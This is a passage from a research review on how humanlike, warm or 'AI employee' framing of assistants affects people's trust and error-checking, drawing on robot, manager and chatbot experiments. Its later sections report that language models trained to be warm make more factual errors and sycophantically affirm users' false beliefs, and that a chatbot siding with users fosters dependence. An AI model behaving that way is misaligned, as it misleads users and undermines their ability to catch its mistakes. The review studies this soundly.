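The soldiers' attachment is closer to what an office worker might feel after a year with an assistant than anything in the laboratory studies. But the soldiers steered the robots by remote control, and the robots gave no advice. An operator who is fond of such a robot might lose time protecting it, but she cannot rely too much on its advice, as a writer who is fond of an AI assistant could.

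### Humanlike design changes attitudes more than behavior

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, generally find that people respond well to humanlike machines. *Talking body*, a study of humanlike bodies and voices, summarizes two of them. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and found a medium positive effect, including on perceived trust. The other covered 108 samples with about 11,000 participants who dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI, and also found a positive effect on trust.

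The effect on behavior looks smaller. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005. Giving an automated system a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variation in each of self-reported trust and behavioral measures. Making the face more realistic raised self-reported trust slightly but did not affect behavior. Yee and colleagues worried that participants might have produced even these small effects by acting as they thought the experimenters wanted.

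Carter and colleagues found a similar pattern in later studies. Humanlike features did not change how people behaved with a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone searching for potholes or an industrial robot. They reduced trust in a computer tutor and in another industrial robot, whose face people found distracting. A photograph of a young doctor in a medical app, however, increased trust and reliance among young participants but not older ones.

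Carter and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to measuring error detection. Ninety-three students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system called SAM, which was right half the time. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. It spoke in a monotone, in a voice that rose and fell at random, or in a voice that rose when SAM was wrong and fell when it was right. The researchers calculated d′ from how often students accepted SAM's correct and incorrect advice.

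| SAM's design | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 |
| Humanoid robot | 3.06 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 |
| Voice with random inflection | 2.16 |
| Voice with informative inflection | 4.54 |

The comparison of the two faces is weak because students rated them as equally humanlike. The voices are a better test because students rated the randomly inflected voice as clearly more humanlike than the monotone, yet it made them no better or worse at telling good advice from bad. The informative voice helped a great deal, but it had an advantage that no real assistant has, since it signaled every one of its errors and the students had practiced recognizing the signal.

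For a writer checking drafts, random inflection is a bit like a cheerful remark attached to every answer, right or wrong. It makes the assistant seem more human without showing her where the errors are. That kind of humanlike manner was harmless in this experiment. But the students got feedback after every ship, which constantly reminded them that SAM was often wrong, while a writer may not find out about an error for weeks.

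More recent findings are also mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review published in September 2026, includes several experiments in which humanlike qualities had no effect on trust or had one only under certain conditions. In one experiment, describing the adviser as more human affected whether people took its advice only after the analysis accounted for how competent they thought it was. In another, warmth affected trust more than competence did when a chatbot was humanlike, and the reverse was true when it was machinelike. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a 2025 thesis based on video experiments, suggests that people base their trust more on an agent's performance than on its humanlike looks or behavior.

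Humanlike design might also affect who gets the blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* takes its title from the result of an experiment in which 31 people accepted or rejected an agent's advice. If people blame a humanlike subordinate less for a mistake, they may not be handing responsibility over to it, as we would expect if rapport led people to miss errors by making them feel that responsibility was shared. They might just be more forgiving. A sample of 31 is too small to decide between these explanations.

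### From robots to text assistants

Most office assistants have no body, so evidence from robots is useful only if the body doesn't cause the effect. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) compared robots with and without a physical presence, and then compared a talking humanoid with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

Participants played drone operators. They saw eight images flash by, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one had been marked. An artificial agent agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The agent's responses were random, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

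In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-size humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1% before they heard from the robot and 53.8% after it had disagreed. Its physical presence had no detectable effect on how often they reversed their answers.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how humanlike the agent was:

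| Agent | Answers reversed when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid with speech, gestures and facial expressions | 67.9% |
| Camera-equipped machine with the same speech | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its verdict in a text box | 65.1% |

People gave way to the text box nearly two-thirds of the time. Conversation raised that rate by about four percentage points, and a humanlike body did not raise it further. The comparison may understate the effect of sociability, because even the text-box machine explained the task aloud at the start. It also provides little evidence about affection, since participants found the three agents about equally likable.

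Beliefs about the agent's competence seem to explain more. People who rated the agent as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, and on average they thought it was better at the task than they were. This is consistent with cognitive trust, but they gave these ratings after the task, and some may have wanted to justify deferring. Participants who stuck to their answer had also started out more confident than those who changed it.

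People's tendency to defer to a confident-seeming adviser when they are unsure should therefore carry over to text. A writer who half remembers the syntax of a command is in much the same position as someone who half remembers an image. But she can usually look the command up or run it, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no way to check. Their reversal rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often office workers would accept errors they could test.

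In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis on memory and misinformation, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly from a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how far the statement misled people, even when the researcher drew attention to how much they trusted the source. People can apparently absorb false details from a source regardless of how they feel about its appearance.

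The emergency in the evacuation study, with its smoke and alarm, is much harder to compare to office work. A writer reviewing an installation guide can reread the text and rarely has to decide in seconds. The evacuation robot's faults were also obvious, whereas a wrong version number in a fluent paragraph can look just like a right one. Results from the robot studies may therefore overestimate the pressure to comply and underestimate how hard the errors are to notice.

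People may also use a text assistant every day for months, but almost none of this research follows them for that long. The September 2026 review includes one study of people already using a virtual personal assistant. Those who saw theirs as more humanlike had more trust in its integrity (its ability to act in good faith). Seeing an assistant as humanlike may build trust over time, but people may also start to see an assistant as more human because it has served them well.

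## Managers reviewing the work of an AI employee

Some companies now give an AI agent (a program that can carry out tasks on its own) a name, a job title and a place on the organization chart. People might check such an agent's work less carefully even if they aren't fond of it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving managers the same documents but varying who was said to have drafted them. On average, the stated author made no detectable difference to how many errors managers found. But managers whose own firms list AI agents on organization charts found fewer errors when told that an "AI employee" had drafted the documents.

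The experiment varied a role label, and did not measure liking or attachment. The managers never even exchanged a message with the AI employee.

### How common AI employees are

Wiles, of Boston University, and three colleagues at the consulting firm BCG's Henderson Institute surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organization charts or on "work charts", which show people and AI agents together, and 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

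Wiles and colleagues define an AI employee as an agent with a standing role, such as a set of tasks, access to data or some authority to act. They illustrate this with an invented agent called Heath Ledger, which processes a company's invoices. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a memo about any discrepancies and can schedule routine invoices for payment, but a manager must approve each payment. The same software could work as an ordinary tool, but the manager would then request each piece of work herself instead of approving work that arrives without her asking.

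Some companies take the idea of an AI employee literally. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) quotes a manager who called an agent named Scout "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

The share of all companies that list AI agents on their org charts is probably below 23%. That figure is a share of managers, and large firms, which employ many managers, are more likely to list agents. Of the managers whose firms list agents, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the other managers. Wiles and colleagues also cite surveys in which only 23% to 35% of organizations had adopted such agents, so it would be surprising if nearly a quarter already listed them. Their participants came from a commercial network of experts and were keen on AI, which may have raised the figure further.

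### The experiment

In January 2026, about a week after the survey, the managers had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets, all with planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three introductions:

| Group | What the managers read | Managers analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | They had drafted the documents with an AI tool that they had recently started using | 261 |
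| AI employee | ALEX-3, their AI employee, had drafted the documents. It had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the organization chart | 274 |
| Human employee | Alex, their employee, had drafted the documents. Alex had also joined six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the chart | 278 |

Of the 1,261 managers surveyed, 857 took part in the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check and could score reviews from 713 of the remaining 813.

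ALEX-3 and the tool differ in more than job title. ALEX-3 has a name and six months of service, while the tool is new and the manager has operated it herself. She might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an agent that has been kept on for six months. Alex, the human employee, has the same length of service and reporting line as ALEX-3, so the human group helps to separate the effect of being an AI employee from that of being any employee.

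The researchers measured performance mainly by F1, which combines recall and precision. They also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. Nearly everyone said yes when the answer didn't affect their rewards, so a second version of the question tied the answer to reward tickets. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if she had caught more than half. If she declined, her tickets stayed the same. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organization's leaders.

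### A null average and a large subgroup effect

Across all firms, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on any main outcome at the 5% level. The average F1 was 0.481 with the AI tool and 0.003 lower with ALEX-3. The human label made no difference to F1 either.

The effects were much larger among managers whose firms listed AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome | AI-tool average, all firms | Effect of ALEX-3, all firms | AI-tool average, firms listing agents | Effect of ALEX-3, firms listing agents |
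|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 |
| Asked for another review when tickets were at stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The null average and the subgroup effect are compatible because most managers worked at firms that did not list AI agents. Those managers scored 0.015 higher with ALEX-3, a difference small enough to be chance. If 77% of managers gain 0.015 and 23% lose 0.069, the average change is

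0.77 × 0.015 + 0.23 × (−0.069) = −0.004

which is almost exactly the average effect that the researchers found.

Precision fell along with recall in the subgroup, though the evidence for the fall in precision is weaker. If managers had only become more cautious about flagging errors, they would have flagged fewer, but a larger share of their flags should have been right. A fall in both measures looks more like hurried or inattentive checking. The researchers do not report how long managers spent on each document, so it is hard to tell whether they skipped passages or read them and missed the errors.

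Managers at firms that list AI agents were also somewhat less accurate with the ordinary tool, with an F1 of 0.44 compared with 0.49 at other firms. Yet 66% of them said in the survey that they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. As with the pilots who described how they check fire alerts, people's accounts of their checking are a poor guide to how well they check.

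### Who feels responsible

Wiles and colleagues attribute the subgroup result to an "accountability wedge", a gap between who feels responsible for a mistake and who can be held responsible.

A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is likely to regard the result as her own work, much as she would a spreadsheet. If an employee drafts it, she may feel that the employee shares the blame for any mistakes. This is partly true of a human employee, whom the company can retrain, discipline or dismiss. An AI employee also seems to share the blame, but the company cannot punish it. One manager told the researchers, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI", and added that a mistake was "on the technology". The manager feels less responsible for the errors she misses, even though nobody else has become answerable for them.

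The explanation also draws on a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. The manager keeps the right to approve the budget, but if she relies on ALEX-3's account of its contents, she has given up much of her control over the decision.

In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles told HCAMag that someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks they made it. If they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may eventually conclude that Steve made the mistake. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a company where this already happens. Its agent is called Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

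Wiles and colleagues expected the "employee" label to matter mainly at firms that list AI agents on their organizational charts, because managers there would find the idea of an AI employee credible. A manager at a firm that has never done this may treat "ALEX-3, your AI employee" as an odd name for software.

The data fit this account better than they fit excessive trust in the AI. Managers were no more confident about signing off ALEX-3's documents than the tool's. At firms that list agents, they also asked for another review of ALEX-3's documents more often, which would be unlikely if they thought it made few errors. These results are evidence against the idea that rapport leads to missed errors by making people overestimate an assistant's accuracy. They are more consistent with people handing over responsibility, as some students in the flight simulator reported doing.

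The experiment does not show that the shift in responsibility caused the missed errors. Managers assigned responsibility after the review, so some who had checked carelessly may have assigned more of it to the AI to excuse themselves. To test which came first, researchers would need to vary who is answerable and see whether recall changes.

The extra requests for review can also be interpreted in more than one way. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described them as "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026) for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, and they do create work for colleagues. But managers had tickets at stake, so asking for another review was a bet that they had caught fewer than half of the errors. Most would have won that bet if they had caught about 30%, the average that the model implies for ALEX-3's reviewers at these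 firms. The AI-employee label raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points, and many of them may have known that they had reviewed the documents badly. If so, the missed errors are less dangerous when a careful second reviewer is available, though they become more expensive if the company has to pay for one every time.

In a real office, researchers could easily mistake an effect of responsibility for an effect of attachment. Suppose a team names its assistant, adds it to the organization chart and grows fond of it over a year, then misses more of its errors. Fondness might not be the cause, since the assistant's formal role could have the same effect on people who had never used it. A study of attachment would have to compare people who are more and less attached to assistants with the same role.

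### What the human employee adds

The human label did not have the same effect, so the subgroup result probably does not mean that managers check any subordinate's work less carefully than their own. At firms that list AI agents, the researchers estimate that the human label raised F1 by 0.052 and lowered requests for another review by 14 points, compared with the AI tool. The rise in F1 could be due to chance, but neither estimate resembles the effect of ALEX-3. An editor's introduction to O’Donnell's article *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI employees appear to be "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates".

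Average F1 was almost identical for the tool, ALEX-3 and Alex. Krass's report that managers were most careful when they believed a person had done the work is therefore not true overall. At most, it holds at firms that list AI agents.

Wiles and colleagues print the subgroup averages only for the AI tool, but their model's coefficients make it possible to work out approximate averages for the other two groups:

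| At firms that list AI agents | AI tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Asked for another review when tickets were at stake | 50% | 69% | 45% |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | 46% | 56% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 25% | 0% |

The gaps between ALEX-3 and the tool are smaller here than the published effects. For example, the responsibility managers assign to themselves falls by about 5 points instead of 9. The results differ because the researchers assumed in their main model that replacing the AI tool with a human has the same effect at firms that list AI agents as at firms that do not. They made this assumption to get more precise estimates.

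That assumption fails for the responsibility assigned to the AI. Managers reviewing Alex's work assigned none to an AI at either kind of firm. Those reviewing the tool's work assigned it 12% at firms that do not list agents and 19% at firms that do. The model cannot fit both patterns, so it estimates the tool's average at firms that list agents as about 16%. ALEX-3's average of 25% is roughly 8 points above that estimate but only 6 points above the actual 19%.

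By a similar calculation, the direct fall in F1 is about 0.05 instead of 0.069, and the direct rise in requests for another review is about 19 points instead of 22. These figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded and the model adjusts for other differences between managers. All the effects keep the same direction. The data suggest that these managers check an AI employee's work less well than that of either a tool or a human employee. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the comparison with a human employee, because the gap in F1 between ALEX-3 and Alex is larger, at about 0.08.

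The researchers also reran their model with the human group as the point of comparison. This is the same model written differently, so it gives the same estimate of how much more ALEX-3 lowers F1 at firms that list agents than at other firms (0.084, with a standard error of 0.039). They take the result as evidence that employee labels in general do not explain the effect, but it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

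### How strong the subgroup evidence is

The researchers do not say how many of the subgroup's managers were in each of the three label groups. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms that list AI agents, the subgroup had about 187, or roughly 62 per label. The averages for the AI-tool group imply about the same number. Only 713 of the 813 had an F1 score, which leaves about 55 per label in the subgroup for the main result.

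Groups this small give imprecise estimates. The paper's graphs show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so exclude zero more easily. The 95% interval for the fall of 0.069, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from almost zero to about 0.13. The true effect could be nearly twice as large as the estimate or too small to matter.

Even that interval depends on the assumption about the human label. With about 55 managers reviewing ALEX-3's work and about 55 reviewing the tool's, a direct comparison would need a gap of roughly 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level, and the gap is probably nearer 0.05. The rise in requests for another review is better supported, because a rise that large would be unlikely by chance alone, even with samples this small.

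It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the results. Testing enough ways of dividing a sample will probably produce a significant difference by chance. Wiles and colleagues tested four divisions: organization charts, daily AI use, the technology industry and company size. If the label had no effect anywhere and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 19%.

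The team registered the experiment on January 6, 2026, three days before it began. The public entry, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the three labels, the outcomes and an expected sample of around 790, close to the 813 the researchers analyzed. It does not mention organization charts or list the division of responsibility as an outcome. Both may appear in the attached analysis plan, but the plan is not public. The researchers write in the paper that they registered their outcomes in advance, but they do not say this about the subgroup. Until they release the plan, readers should treat the subgroup result as a promising hypothesis.

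Some details support the finding about firms with AI agents on their organization charts. Managers answered the question about these charts before they saw any label, so the labels could not have influenced their answers. The researchers also had a reason to expect a difference at these firms, and several outcomes changed in the direction expected under their explanation. None of the other three ways of dividing the sample produced the same pattern, which makes it less likely that these firms stood out only because they were large, technology-focused or full of daily AI users.

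However, the researchers randomized only the label, not whether a manager's company listed AI agents on its chart. Managers at companies that did were more likely than the others to hold lower-level managerial posts (43% compared with 30%) and to have a boss who encouraged them to use AI (71% compared with 53%). These differences, or others that nobody measured, might explain why the label mattered more at those companies. The experiment therefore does not show that adding an agent to the chart would make a company's managers less careful. Testing that would require randomizing which teams add one.

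### "18% fewer errors"

The paper's summary reports a 16% fall in "error catching". This figure is the 0.069 fall in F1 divided by the subgroup's average F1 of 0.44 with the AI tool. F1 also depends on precision, so managers did not necessarily catch 16% fewer errors. HCAMag reports the same figure for the July 2026 version, which has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*.

BCG's publicity gives a different figure. According to BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a summary of a piece in *The Wall Street Journal*, repeats the figure.

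The 18% probably refers to recall. In the subgroup, recall fell by 0.071 from an average of 0.37, or 19%. Adding the model's coefficients gives a slightly higher starting point of 0.393, and the same drop from there is 18%. So 16% and 18% are most likely two measures of the same subgroup result, and 18% is closer to what people usually mean by catching fewer errors.

The 18% figure comes from about a quarter of the managers, those at firms with AI agents on their organization charts, and only around 110 of them were reviewing the work of ALEX-3 or the AI tool. Across everyone whose reviews the researchers could score, recall fell by 0.003 from 0.411, or less than 1%. Both BCG summaries describe a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning the subgroup, so a reader would naturally assume that the "AI employee" label made managers in general miss more errors. Rogelberg also leaves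 out the subgroup, but The Star explains that the effect appeared only at those firms.

Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also attributed survey findings to the experiment in a summary for the BCG Henderson Institute. They wrote that a randomized experiment had found that humanizing AI can erode professional identity and trust. In the March paper, those findings come from the survey, where managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate tended to report more worry about their jobs and less trust in how the company would use AI. This correlation cannot show that the presentation caused the worry. When the researchers randomly assigned the AI-employee label, concern about job security barely changed.

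## Warm and neutral chatbots

The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents never talked to it, so that experiment could not show whether an assistant's manner affects how well people check its answers. A team in the Netherlands tested this more directly by comparing warm and neutral chatbots. People agreed with more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers in the first experiment, but warmth made no detectable difference to people's decisions in the second. Warmth may also affect how many mistakes there are to catch, because some ways of making a model friendlier seem to make it less accurate.

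### The same answers in two styles

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that suggested an answer to each. For each participant, three suggestions were right and three, chosen at random, were wrong. One question was which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The answer was Colombia, but the chatbot told about half the participants it was Venezuela. The researchers picked wrong answers that often turn up in search results, so the mistakes looked plausible.

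Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. The warm chatbot's answers were rewrites of the neutral one's, so that only the style would differ. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Both chatbots made the same errors, so this is close to the comparison needed to separate the effect of friendliness from ordinary automation bias.

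Participants could search the web, question the chatbot further or consult other AI tools. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

The difference in warmth was modest. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot's answers 5.66 for warmth and the neutral chatbot's 4.78. Both ratings are above the midpoint, so participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

### How much warmth raised agreement

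People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The coefficient for warmth was 0.72 (p = .030) in a logistic regression, a model that measures effects on the logarithm of the odds. Raising *e* to the power of the coefficient turns it into an odds ratio:

e^0.72 ≈ 2.05

The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, but this does not mean that people agreed twice as often. For example, someone who accepts 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers has odds of 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.05 gives odds of 1.37 with the warm chatbot, which is a probability of 1.37/2.37, or about 58%. The 40% is illustrative but realistic, since the model implies about 35% for a typical participant with the neutral chatbot.

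The true effect could be much smaller or larger. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.9, so agreement could rise from the same 40% baseline to anywhere between 42% and 72%. The model also estimates the effect on one person answering one question. The change in the group's average would be smaller, because participants varied widely in how readily they agreed with the chatbot, and those who nearly always or nearly never agree have little room to change. By a standard approximation, an average rate of 40% across the group would rise to about 53%, not 58%.

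When right and wrong answers are pooled, the coefficient for warmth falls to 0.47 and is not significant (p = .077). This is arguably the most direct test of the researchers' prediction that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot's answers in general. They estimated the effect of warmth in several models of agreement and accuracy, and only the one for agreement with wrong answers reached significance. A standard correction for just two tests would lower the threshold to .025, and that result would no longer be significant.

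Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, with a coefficient of 0.72. But the coefficient for right answers was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). The difference is far too small to show that warmth works differently on wrong answers. A simpler interpretation is that warmth made people more willing to accept the chatbot's suggestions, right or wrong.

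In signal detection terms, this would be more a change in criterion than in discrimination. Suppose people accept 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 75% of its right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. Applying the two coefficients then gives the figures below.

| Illustration | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
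| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 58% |
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.21 | 0.62 |

People's ability to tell correct answers from errors (discrimination) hardly changes, but their threshold for accepting an answer (the criterion) shifts well towards acceptance, as it did for the technical writer. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, this shift would improve most people's scores.

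Warmth did not detectably change how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is limited reassurance about error detection, because accuracy also depends on whether people could find the right answer. Each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong suggestion of Venezuela could still pick another wrong country. Agreement with the chatbot is therefore the better measure of whether people caught its error.

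### Trust and checking

Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but the estimates were imprecise. For opening ordinary web pages, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.1 to 3, so the experiment could have missed a large change in either direction.

Checking seemed to be a personal habit. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher (about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale) had 93% lower odds of opening an ordinary web page. More trusting participants were also less likely to consult other AI tools but more likely to message the chatbot, and some were in effect asking it to confirm its own claim.

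Trust also predicted agreement with wrong answers. A difference of one standard deviation in trust had an odds ratio of 2.0, about the same effect as the change from a neutral to a warm chatbot. The trust questions were mostly about whether AI chatbots are reliable and dependable, so they measured cognitive trust more than affection.

However, participants answered the questions about trust after the task. Those who checked were more likely to discover that the chatbot was often wrong, which may have lowered their trust in chatbots. Lower trust could therefore be a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

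The timing also complicates the result for warmth. The model compares people with equal trust, so the coefficient of 0.72 would leave out any increase in agreement that came from the warm style making people trust chatbots more. The researchers suggest that when sources conflict and people are unsure, warmth makes them more likely to side with the chatbot without noticing its influence. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a negative. This fits the suggestion but does not establish it, because people often leave out influences they are aware of.

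Checking more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers, perhaps because people stopped once they found a page that agreed with the chatbot. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but they did no better on the questions for which they consulted those tools more. Their advantage may therefore come from the kind of people they are rather than from consulting the tools.

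### A second experiment, without a right answer

The same team ran a larger experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), participants read about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget that set aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

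Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments. The warm versions praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The tailored versions explained their points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants had an assistant with both features, and others had one with neither.

| Assistant | Loss of confidence in the experts, compared with the plain assistant |
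|---|---|
| Warm only | 7.2 points less |
| Tailored only | 7.1 points less |
| Warm and tailored | 3.6 points less (could be chance) |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive, possibly because it seemed more competent. Participants rated it highest on competence-based trust, although the differences between the assistants were not significant. They may also have seen praise and personal references as attempts to persuade them. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words added no information about the budget.

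The assistant's style made no detectable difference to decisions. Among participants who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The study had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so it is hard to say how many would have switched anyway, but the imbalance suggests that the assistant had considerable influence.

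Participants' decisions to stick with the budget or reject it do not measure error detection, because the researchers designed the dispute so that neither side was right. Switching was sensible only if the counterarguments were good. The experiment therefore measures reliance but cannot show whether participants relied too much.

The second experiment is still relevant to whether a warm manner makes people defer, and it does not support that idea. The two experiments' results may differ because warmth matters mainly when people are unsure and care about the answer. Participants in the first experiment earned a small bonus for accuracy, whereas nobody in the second had anything at stake in the imaginary city. Chance may also have contributed to the first result. Only about 290 people in the second experiment had initially approved the budget, so by a rough calculation it could easily have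 missed a difference of less than 10 percentage points.

Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed trust. A possible explanation comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), in which 58 people talked to chatbots whose warmth and competence each varied from minimal to maximal. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the most competent chatbots 2.3 points more than the least competent, but trusted the warmest only 0.6 points more than the least warm. Nearly all of the effect of warmth came between the minimal and medium levels. If ordinary chatbots are already moderately warm, extra praise and emojis may add little trust.

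### Training for warmth and the supply of errors

The Dutch experiments held the assistant's mistakes constant, but outside the laboratory, making a model friendlier may change what it gets wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to be warmer and compared each with its original version (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026).

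The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies warmer without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then trained language models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, and the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

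The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats that range. The average rise was below 9 points on each of the four tests, so the range cannot describe a typical rise on plain questions.

The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user said:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
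|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 points |

To test for sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to their questions, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. They define sycophancy narrowly as affirming users' stated beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. About 7 of the 11 extra points of error would have appeared without the added remarks, because the warm models were less accurate anyway. The other 4 or so reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user.

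Sycophancy can make errors harder to detect because it undermines one of the ways people check their beliefs. If the technical writer asks, "The command needs administrator rights, doesn't it?", a sycophantic assistant may confirm her mistake. She then seems to have two independent reasons to believe it, although the assistant has only repeated what she said.

### Whether warmth itself caused the errors

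Any additional training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models' shorter answers did not explain their extra errors, which still averaged 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as their originals on standard tests of broad knowledge, and all five did so on mathematics.

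*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this control is not enough. Shi and colleagues trained three models on conversations from the same source but left the replies in one version unchanged. Accuracy on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine fell about as much after training on these ordinary replies (6.3 points on average) as after training on warm ones (5.9 points). They mainly blame the mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

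The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Cold rewrites also change the style of the replies, and learning to answer directly and concisely may have offset the damage from the training itself. If so, comparison with the cold control would exaggerate the harm from warmth. But Shi and colleagues used different models and nearly ten times as many conversations, so their training may have done damage that the shorter training in the *Nature* study did not. Repeating the *Nature* experiment with unchanged replies would help settle this.

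Instructions can also make a model warmer without training. In the *Nature* study, a prompt asking for warmth reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than training did. Shi and colleagues found that a similar prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but raised a small Llama model's score in mathematics from 39% to 65%. They suspect that the long prompt happened to help the model reason. On this evidence, making an assistant friendlier may reduce its accuracy, but a company cannot predict the loss from the tone alone and would have to test for it.

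### Does flattery make people trust an assistant more?

A sycophantic assistant could make more errors and also make users less inclined to look for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, which treated some participants' behavior as justified and others' as unjustified. Those whose chatbot took their side trusted its abilities 8% more and its morals 9% more than the others did, rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. Both groups described the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often.

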